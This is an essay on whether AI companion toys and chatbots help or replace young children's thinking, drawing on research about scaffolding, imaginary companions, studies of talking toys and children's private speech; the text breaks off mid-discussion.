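# Can an AI companion support a child's development without doing the child's thinking?

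## What is the difference between supporting a child's thinking and replacing it?

An AI companion for children is a chatbot, toy or robot that holds open-ended conversations with a child and that its maker presents as a friend, playmate or helper. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) describes three of the better-known ones: Grem, a plush alien; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a small robot. Others are apps on a phone or tablet. Current companions use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. They compose a new reply to whatever the child has just said, whereas older talking dolls played back a few recorded phrases, and they may draw on stored conversations from earlier days. They can therefore join in a game, answer a question about the sky or do a page of homework.

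AI toys are cheap to make. *China's Booming AI Toy Industry Faces Shakeout Soon, Experts Predict* (Zhang, 2025) reports that a chip module, some sensors and batteries will turn an ordinary plush toy into an AI toy, and that the core module can cost as little as 20 yuan (under $3). China's industry ministry valued the country's AI toy market at 24.6 billion yuan (about $3.5 billion) in 2024 and expected it to reach 29 billion yuan in 2025. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) gives an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025, which is best read as an order of magnitude.

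### Who uses them, and at what age

Makers aim AI toys at young children. The US consumer group PIRG tested four in 2025, including a stuffed rocket and a teddy bear, and Data Privacy and Security Insider gives their intended ages as 3 to 12. The most detailed ownership figures come from a December 2025 poll of 1,004 US parents with children up to age 8, reported in *AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026). Among parents with a child under 5, 12% already owned an AI toy, compared with 19% of those with a child aged 5 to 8. Of all the parents, 49% had bought one or were considering it. In the same poll, 12% of children used an AI toy daily and another 15% weekly. That total is higher than the ownership figures, perhaps because some parents counted toys at a friend's house or other gadgets. BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) gives much higher figures for Britain,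 but it counts learning devices such as tablets and covers children up to 16.

Chatbot use rises steeply from about age nine. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports the newest US survey, an October 2026 survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. It found that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. About a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used one at least weekly. A survey of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that 90% had ever used a chatbot, as NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports. The Institute's comparable figure is 65%, but it covers only free time, which probably explains part of the gap.

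Using a chatbot is different from treating it as company. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that in Britain, 56% of those aged 8 to 17 use AI and 11% have used it as someone to talk to or as a friend.

Research on how AI toys affect young children has lagged far behind sales. Spichak reports that a University of Cambridge team searched for studies of AI toys and early development and found seven, all published between 2019 and 2022, before large language models came into wide use. Only one of the toys in those studies, a penguin-shaped reading robot called Luka, is on sale.

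### A test: what can the child do afterwards, alone?

People who worry about AI companions and people who sell them often describe the same behavior. The toy answers the child's questions. Whether that is good for the child depends on what the child can do later, with the companion absent. Call this the child's unaided performance. A companion *supports* a child's thinking if the child's later unaided performance is better than it would have been without that help. It *substitutes* for the child's thinking if it does the mental work that would have developed the ability, so that the child later manages less alone than he or she otherwise would have. As a formula:

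effect of the companion = later unaided performance with the companion in the child's life − later unaided performance without it

A positive result means support, a negative one means substitution, and plenty of help will come out near zero. The second term is easy to forget, but it is needed because children improve with age whatever toys they own. A child who reasons better at six than at five may have gained nothing from the robot. To find out, someone has to compare that child with similar children who spent the same months without one.

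A child's success *during* help is a poor guide to how much of the thinking the child did, because the child and the helper produce it together. A finished puzzle looks the same whether the child placed most of the pieces or watched the helper do it. Better help can make the result more misleading, since the result improves while the child's share of the work shrinks. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he has a chatbot write practice questions, which he then answers by himself. If the chatbot wrote the answers too, they might well look better, but he would get no practice. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to give him a new question to answer without the chatbot.

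In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky defined the *zone of proximal development* as the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the same child can solve with an adult's guidance or together with a more capable peer. In his example, two children both solve problems alone at the level of a typical eight-year-old. When given a leading question or the first step of a solution, one can solve problems meant for children as old as twelve, and the other only problems meant for children up to nine. An ordinary test would give them the same score, but Vygotsky thought they were at quite different points in their development, because he expected a child to do alone tomorrow what the child can do with help today.

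That expectation can be wrong. If the adult supplies the first step every time, the child may learn to continue a task but not to start one. The zone includes only tasks the child can do with help but not alone. Help with easier tasks is at best a convenience, and with harder ones the helper ends up doing the task. Vygotsky died in 1934 with the idea unfinished, and he was writing about human helpers who could watch a child's face. It is an open question whether the idea applies to a talking toy.

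### The moon and the car

A five-year-old in the back of a car at night asks an AI companion why the moon is following them. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget recorded young children who believed that the moon came along on their walks. The moon seems to keep up because it is so far away. When a car drives a hundred metres past a tree that stands a hundred metres from the road, the direction of the tree changes by 45 degrees. Over the same stretch, the direction of the moon, some 384,000 kilometres away, changes by less than a thousandth of a degree.

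Here are three replies that a companion might give.

- "The moon is very, very far away. Close things like trees slide past the window when we drive, but the moon is so far off that it hardly seems to move. That's why it looks as if it's coming with us."
- "I'm not going to tell you. You work it out!"
- "Look at the fence next to the road, and then at the hill a long way off. Which one goes past faster?"

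The first reply is correct and kind, but it already contains the observations, the comparison and the link between distance and apparent movement. The child only has to follow three sentences and perhaps check them against the view.

The refusal avoids replacing the child's thinking but doesn't help with it. The child has to work out everything alone, including that distance matters, which a five-year-old almost certainly can't guess. Most children would say something like "because it likes us" or drop the subject.

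With the third reply, the child has to look twice, compare, put the difference into words and, if all goes well, apply the idea from the hill to the moon. The reply does supply the comparison between near and far, which was arguably the hardest part of the problem but also the part furthest out of the child's reach. Şahin, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, recommends this pattern for children's AI in general, with hints before complete answers and support that fades as the child becomes competent. Psychologists call this scaffolding.

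Under this test, the third reply doesn't always count as support, or the first as substitution. On another drive, with no companion in the car, a parent could ask whether a mountain on the horizon will follow them too. A child who had heard the full explanation might well say yes and say why, while a child who had been asked about the fence might have answered "the fence" and never thought about the moon again. The wording of a reply supports only a guess about its effect, and trials of AI tutors, mostly with learners much older than five, have begun to check such guesses. One full answer matters little either way. The worry is that after hundreds of them, a child will have learned that asking is quicker than looking out of the window.

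### Which work is worth protecting?

Letting a tool do a child's work becomes a problem for development when doing that work is how the child's ability grows. People often hand work over to tools, and they are mostly right to. For example, a lamp spares a child the effort of squinting at a book at dusk, which would not have made the child a better reader.

By that criterion, the same tool can be harmless for one child and harmful for another. A sixteen-year-old checking a physics result loses nothing important by using a calculator, but a seven-year-old learning to add needs to do the adding. When a companion reads a story aloud to a three-year-old, it does decoding that the child could not have done anyway, and the child still has to follow the plot. A six-year-old halfway through learning to read needs to practice that decoding. A designer therefore can't list forbidden kinds of help without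 knowing roughly what the child can already do.

One could fairly object that there is no reason to test children without the companion if they will always have it. Nobody judges a short-sighted child's schoolwork with the glasses off. I think this objection is right for some skills. Which skills a child should still have without the companion is partly a question of values, which no experiment will settle.

 

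The comparison with glasses is weaker for reasoning, because a child needs some reasoning ability to use the companion well. Unlike glasses, a companion can give false information. Klein writes that the toys in Common Sense Media's tests often gave wrong answers to factual questions. In the BSI survey, only 43% of British parents thought their child could judge whether a chatbot's information was accurate. A child who has compared the fence with the hill has some way to notice a silly answer about the moon.

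### Three kinds of work

The work discussed so far is solving problems, where there is an answer and the companion may know it. On the same car journey, a child may also do at least two other kinds of work that a companion could take over: inventing in play, and managing their own attention and feelings.

Suppose the five-year-old decides that the moon is following the car because it is lonely and wants to come home with them. The child's work is now to invent the rest of the story, such as where the moon will sleep, what it eats, and what happens when the sun finds out. There is no correct answer to hold back, and a companion replaces the child's work by offering too many ideas. In NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who studies early language, speaks of "outsourcing that imaginative labor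 to an artificial agent". Suskind finds it plausible that this undercuts creativity, but adds that the consequences are still unknown. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy. Nobody has measured those percentages, but the rule rightly focuses on how much of the inventing the child does. An unaided test for play would be to give the child a cardboard box and no companion, and see what the child makes of it.

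Later in the journey, the child grows bored or frightened of the dark. A companion can fill every dull minute and answer every worry immediately, but then the child may get less practice at waiting, settling down and turning their attention to something else. The test is what the child does the next time they are bored or frightened and alone. The clearest examples come from much older children. A 17-year-old told NPR that she has a chatbot put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed. The 15-year-old with the practice questions also kept asking ChatGPT, before a chemistry test, whether he would be OK. Either habit might help a teenager learn to plan or calm down, or it might take the place of learning to do so, and we can't tell which from the interviews. When Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, over a third of those who used AI had discussed feelings or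 personal problems with it.

These teenagers are a poor model for a five-year-old, who still needs adults' help to calm down much of the time. Being comforted by others is a normal part of how children that age learn to calm themselves. A companion that gave a frightened child a riddle to encourage independence would be misapplying the lesson of the fence and the hill.

A reply can also help with one kind of thinking and spoil another. The question about the fence helps a child who wants to know why the moon keeps up with them, but it ends the game for a child who is deciding where the moon will sleep.

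## What does a child do for an imaginary companion, and what changes when a toy answers back?

Children usually drop a pretend game within a day, but some keep an invented character going for months or years. In 1934 the psychologist Margaret Svendsen defined an imaginary companion as an invisible character that a child names, and plays with or talks about, for at least several months, and that seems real to the child. Svendsen excluded dolls and teddy bears. Since the 1990s most researchers have included toys that the child treats as having a lasting personality, which they call personified objects. A teddy bear would count if the child treats it as someone who hates soup and is afraid of the neighbour's dog, but not if the child only sleeps with it.

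### Why estimates run from about 10% to 65%

*The role of imaginary companion in the life of only children* (Yazdi Panah, Zareei Mahmoodabadi and Dehghani, 2023) summarizes earlier estimates of how many children have an imaginary companion. The estimates usually range from 20 to 35%, and the highest is 65%. A few studies put the figure near 10%.

Much of the spread in estimates comes from different ways of counting. In *Children with Imaginary Companions Focus on Mental Characteristics*, Davis, Meins and Fernyhough (2014) asked 159 five-year-olds whether they had a pretend friend, and separately asked their mothers. The same answers put the share of children with a pretend friend at 14% or 43%, depending on what counts.

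| What counts as a companion | Children | Share of the 159 |
|---|---|---|
| Any companion the child describes convincingly | 68 | 43% |
| The same, but invisible ones only | 47 | 30% |
| Any companion the mother also knows of | 34 | 21% |
| The same, but invisible ones only | 23 | 14% |

It isn't obvious which row is right. The children whose mothers didn't know about the companion said that nobody else knew either, often because it was a secret. A survey of parents misses those companions, but interviewing a child may turn up a character the child made up on the spot to please the interviewer.

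Estimates also depend on whether researchers count only current companions or every companion a child has ever had, which gives the highest figures. *Imaginary Companions, Inner Speech, and Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* (Fernyhough, Watson and colleagues, 2019) reports a figure in between, based on adults' memories. Of the 1,472 adults in its survey, 41% remembered having a companion. Many respondents came to the survey through a newspaper or a book festival, so they may have been more imaginative than most people.

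### The work of keeping a companion

Suppose a five-year-old girl pours tea for an invisible fox. She has to invent the fox, including its name and what it likes to eat, and remember these details the next day. She decides what both of them say. For the fox to be more than a copy of her, it has to want things she doesn't, so she must keep its wishes and knowledge separate from her own. She also knows throughout that the fox isn't real. The psychologist Marjorie Taylor found that children often remind the interviewer that the friend is only pretend.

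Yazdi Panah and colleagues interviewed 34 children without siblings, aged 6 to 9, who had imaginary companions and lived in Mashhad, Iran. A seven-year-old boy said that his companions don't bother him "because I control them, and I write their story." A seven-year-old girl plays teacher and takes her imaginary friend through her school lessons. The friend can know only what she knows, so it can't give her the answer to a sum, but teaching it can give her a reason to go through the sum again aloud.

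Some imaginary companions don't do what the child wants. An eight-year-old girl in Mashhad said that some of hers scare her at night with snakes and spiders, and an eight-year-old boy complained that his nags him about what to do. A nine-year-old boy locks his companions in his toy basket when they annoy him. Among the adults who told Fernyhough and colleagues that they had had a companion, 38% said it sometimes acted of its own accord, and 49% said it didn't. Taylor calls this the "illusion of independent agency". It is an illusion because every word still comes from the child. One seven-year-old's companion urged her to say bad things to her father when he raised his voice, and she told it no, because it would hurt his feelings. She made up both the temptation and the answer, and considered how her father would feel.

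Not every child in Mashhad spoke as if they had made up their companions. A nine-year-old girl said that God had seen she was getting tired and had sent her friends to help. She may have been pretending when she said this, or she may have been less sure than the children Taylor studied that her friends were imaginary.

### What goes along with having a companion

Researchers have compared children who have imaginary companions with children who don't, mostly between the ages of three and seven. None of these studies involved AI. In 1997 Taylor and Stephanie Carlson tested 152 three- and four-year-olds on *theory of mind*, the understanding that other people can see, know or believe something different from oneself. Children with companions did better. Taylor and Carlson suggested that playing with a companion gives a child practice in working out what someone else might be thinking.

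Later studies found advantages in some related skills. In 2008 Anna Roby and Evan Kidd asked 44 children aged four to six to describe one of four similar pictures for an adult behind a screen to pick out. The pictures might show the same clown with a red or green collar and a top hat or bobble hat. Children with companions were better at naming only the detail that mattered. When the children had to listen and choose a picture themselves, the two groups did equally well. Gabriel Trionfi and Elaine Reese reported in 2009 that five-year-olds with companions told richer stories, from a book and about their own lives, although their vocabulary was no larger. In *Self-knowledge in childhood* (2011), Davis, Meins and Fernyhough found that among 80 children aged four to seven, those with companions were less inclined to think an adult would know whether they were hungry or dreaming. Each of these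 tasks depends on noticing what another person does or doesn't know, and a child who speaks for two characters would get practice at this. Davis, Meins and Fernyhough also linked companions to private speech in 2013.

Imaginary companions don't seem to be a substitute for missing friends. Tracy Gleason's studies of preschool children found no sign that those with companions had trouble making real friends. Those children also described their relationship with the companion much as other children described a real, mutual friendship.

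The 2014 study of five-year-olds shows a possible limit to the advantage. An interviewer asked each child to talk about a best friend, and a researcher who didn't know which children had imaginary companions sorted the remarks. "He's kind when I hurt myself" counted as a remark about the friend's mind, and "She rides a bicycle" did not. On average, 30% of the remarks by children with companions were about the friend's mind, compared with 13% for the others. Each child made only about five remarks, so the difference was about one remark per child.

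The same children took six theory-of-mind tests. In one, they had to predict where a character would look for something when the character was mistaken about where it was. The groups scored almost the same across the six tests, 4.2 and 4.0 out of 6. Mothers and teachers also did not rate the children with companions as kinder or better behaved. Davis and colleagues conclude that the ability to work out what someone believes is different from the habit of thinking about it. Having a companion was associated with the habit. Davis and colleagues also suggest that Taylor and Carlson's 1997 study got a different result because two of its three tasks were more about differences in perspective, such as how a thing looks and what it really is, than about beliefs.

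### Why these comparisons can't show a benefit

Children choose whether to have a companion. A child who is already curious about people's thoughts may be more likely to invent somebody who has thoughts, and parents who enjoy make-believe may encourage both the companion and the storytelling. Davis and colleagues controlled for vocabulary and the family's social position, but they couldn't control for everything. They point out that the companions the mothers knew of had lasted 25 months on average, probably longer than the child had known the friend from school. Thinking about the friend is therefore unlikely to have led to the companion, but an interest in minds that began at two or three could still have led to both.

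An experiment would have to give companions to some children and not to others. Davis, King and colleagues (2022) took a first step towards this in *When my mummy and daddy aren't looking at me*. Over three months they encouraged nine schoolchildren to create companions, and seven still had them six months later. As the children described them in interviews, the new companions resembled those that other children had invented unprompted, except that more were animals. The paper's title quotes a child whose companion helped with maths when the child's parents weren't looking.

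The study included only nine children, so it can't show whether companions improve anything, and it wasn't designed to. But it does make a proper trial conceivable. Researchers could randomly assign children to three groups, encourage the first to invent companions, give the second a talking toy, leave the third alone, and compare the groups' storytelling a year later.

The evidence on pretend play in general has a similar gap. In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026), Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues cite a review of 34 studies that found that children who pretend more, or better, tend to be more socially competent. They also cite an experiment in which games of dramatic pretending improved four-year-olds' control of their emotions. But the psychologist Angeline Lillard and colleagues have questioned whether pretending itself causes broad gains. Showing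 that AI toys harm development by replacing pretend play would therefore require evidence that the toys do replace it and that the lost play would have helped children develop.

### Is half the conversation too much?

Linn and Franz (2026) wrote *More Tech, Less Play* for Fairplay, a US group that campaigns for child-led play and wants young children kept away from AI toys. They argue that because a doll is silent, the child has to bring it to life and can make it a friend one day and an enemy the next. An AI toy, they say, controls "half of any conversation" and leaves the child to react. Jason Yip, who studies children and technology at the University of Washington, makes a similar point in UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026). He says children have always lent their imagination to toys, and now the toy comes with an "imitation of imagination".

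The rule of 90% child and 10% toy expresses the same concern, and it is older than today's AI toys. The psychologists Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff were already giving it to Christmas shoppers in Medical Xpress' *More expensive = more educational is not the right formula* (2008), when electronic toys sang, talked and told children which button to press. Hirsh-Pasek's reason was that the child should command the toy and not the other way round. The pair returned to the rule in a December 2025 essay, *The Perfect Toy?*

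If the percentages referred to who does the talking, the rule would also count against playing with other children. A five-year-old friend supplies half the words and half the plot, yet hardly anyone thinks this keeps a child from using their imagination. Linn and Franz value play with other children, partly because a quarrel over a ball teaches them to share and negotiate. The problem with a talking toy therefore can't be how much of the talking it does.

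Who directs the play matters more. A child decides everything when playing with a teddy bear but has to persuade a friend, which means explaining the idea, finding out what the friend wants and usually giving something up. An AI toy could in principle resemble either of them. It could also let the child do little deciding or persuading, by choosing the activities as an adult would while never wanting anything that the child has to take into account. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* raises the concern about toys that want nothing when it contrasts an "ever-compliant" toy with real three- and four-year-olds, who don't give in so easily.

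AI toys do better on some of the other questions that Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff told shoppers to ask. They warned against toys that accept only one right answer, and a language model will accept almost anything. They also asked whether several children could play with the toy together.

### Gabbo and the imaginary present

Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy robot from the company Curio. Linn and Franz give the children's ages as three to five. They were filmed at children's centres in London, and the project focused on families from disadvantaged areas. Afterwards the researchers talked to each child, with the help of a drawing activity, and to a parent.

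The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a three-year-old offering the AI toy Gabbo an imaginary present. Gabbo answered, "I can't open the present", and changed the subject. The answer was true, but it ended the game. The child had already invented the present, and Gabbo could easily have asked what was inside. A silent teddy would have done better, because the child could have opened the present for it.

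Gabbo did no better with feelings. A three-year-old, whom Linn and Franz call Joshua, asked the toy several times whether it was sad, and it eventually said that it was feeling great. When Joshua said that he was sad himself, the toy misheard him and replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." Linn and Franz point out that Joshua had attributed sadness to the toy before he spoke of his own. Children often do this with a teddy, which they can imagine to be as sad as they need it to be. This is harder with Gabbo because the toy presents itself as cheerful.

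When a five-year-old declared their love for Gabbo, the toy answered with a "friendly reminder" to stick to its guidelines. Other children hugged and kissed the toy, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, warned against reading too much into this behaviour, since the children may have been using their imaginations. Children also kiss teddies, but they may think Gabbo "loves them back", as one nursery practitioner put it.

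Playing with others was also difficult, because Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's and sometimes ignored interruptions. Even so, most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate.

The films show how play with Gabbo can go wrong. They can't show that the children pretended less than they would have with an ordinary toy, because nobody watched the same children with Gabbo switched off. Nobody tested how the children played later without it, either.

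### Older children fight back

In October 2025, eight children aged 6 to 11 spent two sessions at the University of Washington with Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues recorded more than four hours of video for *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026). The children belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology, so they were probably more used to looking for faults than most children.

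The children began by asking the toys their names, birthdays and favourite colours, as if meeting a new child. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three of them squealed and one hugged it. They would have had to make up these answers for an imaginary companion, but here they collected them as facts. One boy wrote on a sticky note that the toy couldn't draw and that he wished it could.

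When the children tried to take charge, the toys often didn't respond as they wanted. A girl asked Grem for a story and then told it to continue, but the toy either fell silent or asked what she would like to do today. Two boys asked for music, and the toy told them to use the company's app. Another pair thought the toy was "advertising". A boy called Elias (the names are pseudonyms) told his toy to go to bed, but it went on talking because it recognised only the words "go to sleep". He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times." He and his partner then told the toy it was under arrest, but that didn't work either. In the end they adapted their game to the toy and asked for a joke, which was one of the things it kept offering.

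The toys also turned down roles the children gave them. When children asked a toy to get angry, or asked if they could put it in time-out, it replied that it was there to chat and have fun. Elias announced that he was at college and the toy was in pre-K, the class before kindergarten. The toy went along with this so cheerfully, and lost track of it so often, that he had to keep correcting it. When he boasted that he was smarter, the toy agreed. The teasing got rougher, as children talked about the rubbish dump and one boy talked about killing the toy. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised.

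These scenes show who directs the play better than any word count could. The toys gave way to the children on every opinion, but hardly ever on what to do. A friend of the same age would more likely have argued about who was smarter and then agreed to play something else.

The children didn't stop imagining, though. Two boys put their toy under arrest, and another called his evil and questioned it about the accusation. In the comics they drew, some children threw the toy away or put it in the sea as a punishment, while others patiently prompted it or haggled with it. Arguably, the harsher children had found the only role the toy could play convincingly, that of a villain who won't listen. The study covered only eight children and one company's toys, and Dangol and colleagues don't claim that it shows how children in general play with AI. The children were also all older than three to five,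 the ages that most concern people who worry about pretend play.

### What if the child writes the character?

Much of the trouble in Washington came from characters that adults had written in advance. Curio's website presents Grok as a fearless rocket and Grem as a wise, warm-hearted storyteller. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which children wrote the characters themselves. At five US primary schools, 76 children aged 7 to 9 each chose a familiar toy, such as a plush bear, a guitar or a tennis ball, and filled in its job, personality and rules on a website called ToyTalk. A language model then played the toy, and the children typed or spoke to it.

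The largest group of children, about 40%, gave their toys a job helping or looking after people. Two-thirds wanted the toy to be warm in some way, such as kind or happy, and 58% said it mustn't be rude or mean. Hardly any asked for a clever toy. Some based the toy's abilities on its usual purpose, like the child whose guitar would play when someone was sad, while others added new ones, such as making a tennis ball fly.

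The children kept inventing once the toy could talk. One told a toy called Stitch that its full name was Stitch Hawaii McCauley and that it had a sister called Angel. Another had given a toy shark a job at the Krusty Krab, the burger restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When the shark mentioned its boss, the child ordered a burger and asked where the boss was and whether the shark was off work yet. Here the toy's replies seem to have given the child more to play with, as a friend's would.

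The model often lost or contradicted details a child had decided. Xiao and colleagues found 36 such episodes. In 34 of them the child corrected the character, for example by telling a toy, "Your name is Will", and in some cases checked later that the correction had held. These children clearly felt that the character was theirs. The result should be discounted somewhat because the workshop taught them to test the toys, their teachers had deliberately switched on factual errors for one lesson, and the toys were pictures on a school computer. Still, it suggests that children of seven to nine can keep control of a character that talks back, if the design lets them. A three-year-old couldn't fill in the form and would need another way to tell the toy who it is.

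Parents in one small study wanted something similar. Oh and colleagues interviewed ten US parents, nine of them with graduate degrees, whose children were aged 4 to 15. The researchers described an AI playmate but didn't show them a working one, so the interviews are evidence of what the parents hoped and feared, not of how such a playmate affects children. The parents wanted the child to lead. One said that boredom is important because it makes children create new worlds. Another feared a playmate that would never argue: "They'll just do anything you say." A third wanted the AI to have "healthy disagreements" with her child. Half of the ten opposed the whole idea.

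Some parents also admitted that they find pretending hard. One said it took so much imagination and silliness that she tried to get out of it. They imagined an AI that would whisper ideas to the parent or play one of the characters in a family game. They also thought it might help children who find pretending difficult, such as shy or autistic children. The child would still have a human playmate, and leaving some of the parent's inventing to a machine seems a small loss for an adult. For the child, however, Oh and colleagues warn that if the AI supplies a complete storyline at every pause, the child has less reason to think of what comes next.

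### Which faults would better models fix?

Better technology would fix many of the failures seen in Cambridge and Washington. Gabbo misheard a sad child, and at other times it mistook a parent's voice for the child's. Grem lost track of a story, and Elias's toy didn't recognise that "go to bed" means "go to sleep". No maker can have wanted the reminder about guidelines. Speech recognition and language models have improved quickly, so these mistakes are poor evidence about the toys that children will get in a year or two. Jenny Gibson, who co-wrote the Cambridge report, tells designers in Dezeen (2026) to work closely with child development experts, children and families, which should catch some of the remaining problems.

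Other faults come from what the company wants the toy to do. The company decides to have the toy send children to an app and offer a new activity whenever they try to stop, and it probably also decides to make the toy constantly cheerful. A better model would carry out these decisions more skilfully, so if the toy is instructed to keep the fun going, it would keep children playing for longer.

Better conversation could also make one problem worse by leaving the child less to invent. If the three-year-old offered the same present to a far more capable toy, the toy might gasp, unwrap a dragon's egg, name the baby dragon Ember and propose flying to a volcano to find its mother. The child would probably be delighted, but had been about to say what was in the box and would now only have to agree. "Ooh, what is it?" would make a duller script but leave the inventing to the child. A company that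 compared the two replies by how long children kept listening might well choose the dragon story.

In pretend play, a more skilful toy is not necessarily more harmful, although Linn and Franz conclude that such toys will be more compelling "and, therefore, more harmful." Following a child's lead also takes skill, because a toy has to recognise an imaginary present before it can ask what is inside. Whether the child benefits depends on whether the makers use that skill to follow or to lead. None of these studies tested a toy built to follow a child of three or four.

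Disagreement is harder to get right. Dangol and colleagues suggest that toys might set limits or show discomfort when children are cruel to them, as a playmate would. This could give a child another point of view to consider, but it could also convince a four-year-old that the toy is really hurt. The Cambridge researchers already worry that children will think the toy loves them. Keeping the disagreement inside the game might avoid this problem. For example, the toy could play a dragon that also wants the treasure, and the child would have to outwit it or bargain with it. The child would still face an opponent with its own wishes, without anyone pretending that the toy has feelings after the game ends.

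## What is private speech for, and can a talking device disturb or encourage it?

Children playing with a silent toy often talk the whole time, partly to the toy and partly to themselves. A five-year-old building a garage out of blocks might say, "Big one first," and then, "No, too wobbly." Psychologists call talking aloud to oneself *private speech*. It usually appears at age two or three and is common until about seven. A toy with a microphone picks it up and may answer it. Whether that matters depends on what private speech does for the child, which psychologists have argued about for a century.

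### Piaget and Vygotsky

Piaget first described this kind of talk in the 1920s and called it egocentric speech. He thought it showed that young children can't yet see things from a listener's point of view, so they talk without making themselves understood. In his view, it did nothing for the child and would fade as the child learned to hold a conversation. If he was right, a toy that answers can't interrupt anything important and might give the child practice at being understood.

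Vygotsky thought private speech was useful and grew out of conversation. An adult helping with a jigsaw says "Start with the corners" or "Where could the blue one go?" After enough of this, the child begins to say such things aloud when working alone, taking over a job the adult used to do. Later the child says them silently, as *inner speech*. Vygotsky regarded private speech as the stage between conversation and inner speech. If he was right, a toy that answers private speech may be interrupting a child who is thinking.

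Vygotsky believed that private speech uses fewer words as it develops, because the speaker already knows the subject. The American behaviourist John B. Watson had claimed that it simply gets quieter. *The Interfunctional Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Private Speech* (Rivera Valdez and López Cortés, 2024) gives the example of "I love tacos, but my mother says they are not that good", which might shrink to "Love tacos… not that good" and still contain both people's opinions. So the more advanced a child's private speech is, the less of it other people or a toy can understand.

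Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's review *Inner Speech* (2015) found that later research mostly supports Vygotsky. Children tend to talk to themselves more when a task is hard. This private speech peaks at around age five, then declines as signs of inner speech increase. But children also use it to pretend, rehearse conversations and express feelings, and adults still use it sometimes.

Piaget was partly right, too. In one experiment that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe, three- and four-year-olds did an unfamiliar sorting task, sometimes alone and sometimes with another person in the room. They commented aloud more when they had company but mumbled about the same amount. Some of the audible commentary therefore seems to be at least partly for an audience.

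### From talking aloud to muttering

In 1986 the psychologist Laura Berk sorted private speech into three levels, which researchers still use.

| Level | What the child does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says things that have nothing to do with the task, such as word play, humming or remarks to an imaginary character | "Dum di dum" |
| 2 | Talks audibly about the task | "I'll do this first" |
| 3 | Whispers, mutters or moves the lips | The child's lips move while he or she looks for the next block |

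The levels suit puzzles better than play, because asking a teddy bear what it wants is irrelevant to a puzzle but central to a game of pretend café.

Rivera Valdez and López Cortés recorded 86 preschoolers in Mexico. The four-year-olds produced almost no Level 3 speech, while the five- and six-year-olds averaged about 1.5 such utterances a minute. The change is probably more gradual than it looks, because the researchers recorded the youngest children only while they played in groups of four, whereas the older ones also had a puzzle to solve, which encourages more muttering.

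### Does talking to oneself help?

Much of the evidence comes from the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the child moves coloured rings between three pegs to match a model in as few moves as possible. Charles Fernyhough and Emma Fradley gave it to five- and six-year-olds in 2005. The children talked to themselves more when the puzzle was harder, and their private speech was linked to how well they did. The link could mean that the talk helped, or that children who plan well have more to say.

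The Mexican results are harder to interpret. Five- and six-year-olds who muttered more finished the puzzle faster, but audible talk about the task was not clearly linked to speed or score. Children who spent more of the time talking to other people were slower and scored lower. But the analysis pooled the two ages, and the six-year-olds were faster and talked to others less, so some of these links may just reflect age.

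If speech helps a child plan, blocking it should make planning worse. Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough tested this in 2010 by having children aged seven to ten do the Tower of London, a planning puzzle, normally, while repeating a word aloud, and while tapping a foot. Repeating a word keeps a child from saying anything else, aloud or silently, whereas tapping is similarly distracting but leaves the child free to speak. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that the children solved fewer puzzles while repeating a word than while tapping, and that those who normally talked to themselves most showed the largest drop. This held only when the researchers told the children to plan ahead, perhaps because otherwise they did little planning for the repetition to disrupt.

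This is much better evidence than a correlation, but the method blocks private and inner speech together, so it can't show that a child needs to speak *aloud*. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough cite a comparison of children aged 5 to 17 in which only the five-year-olds did better when they used more audible speech.

A toy that answers a child interferes less, since the child can still speak freely. But a toy that asks about favourite colours in the middle of a puzzle draws the child's speech away from the puzzle. The child probably plans somewhat less well during the chat, although nobody has measured this.

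In a newer study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let children and adults play a game like *Minecraft* for up to 20 minutes without telling them what to aim for. They then used a language model to identify which of the players' remarks expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!", and which asked a question. Goals made up 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults'. Children whose talk contained a larger share of goals unlocked more of the game's achievements, with a correlation of 0.8, but the share of questions was unrelated to how many they unlocked.

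A correlation of 0.8 is very high, but it comes from only ten children, all at least eight years old. Lidayan and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, didn't adjust for the number of comparisons they made, and call the evidence preliminary. They found no such link among the twelve adults. The cause could also run the other way, because a child who already understands the game can name a sensible goal. Most of the children in the wider study had played *Minecraft* before.

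### Do children with imaginary companions mutter more?

If Vygotsky was right that private speech grows out of conversation, speaking for an imaginary companion might be good practice for it. Davis, Meins and Fernyhough (2013), in *Individual differences in children’s private speech*, looked for a link between private speech and having an imaginary companion in 148 five-year-olds, 68 of whom had one. These seem to be largely the same children as in their 2014 study of how children describe their friends, so the two results aren't independent.

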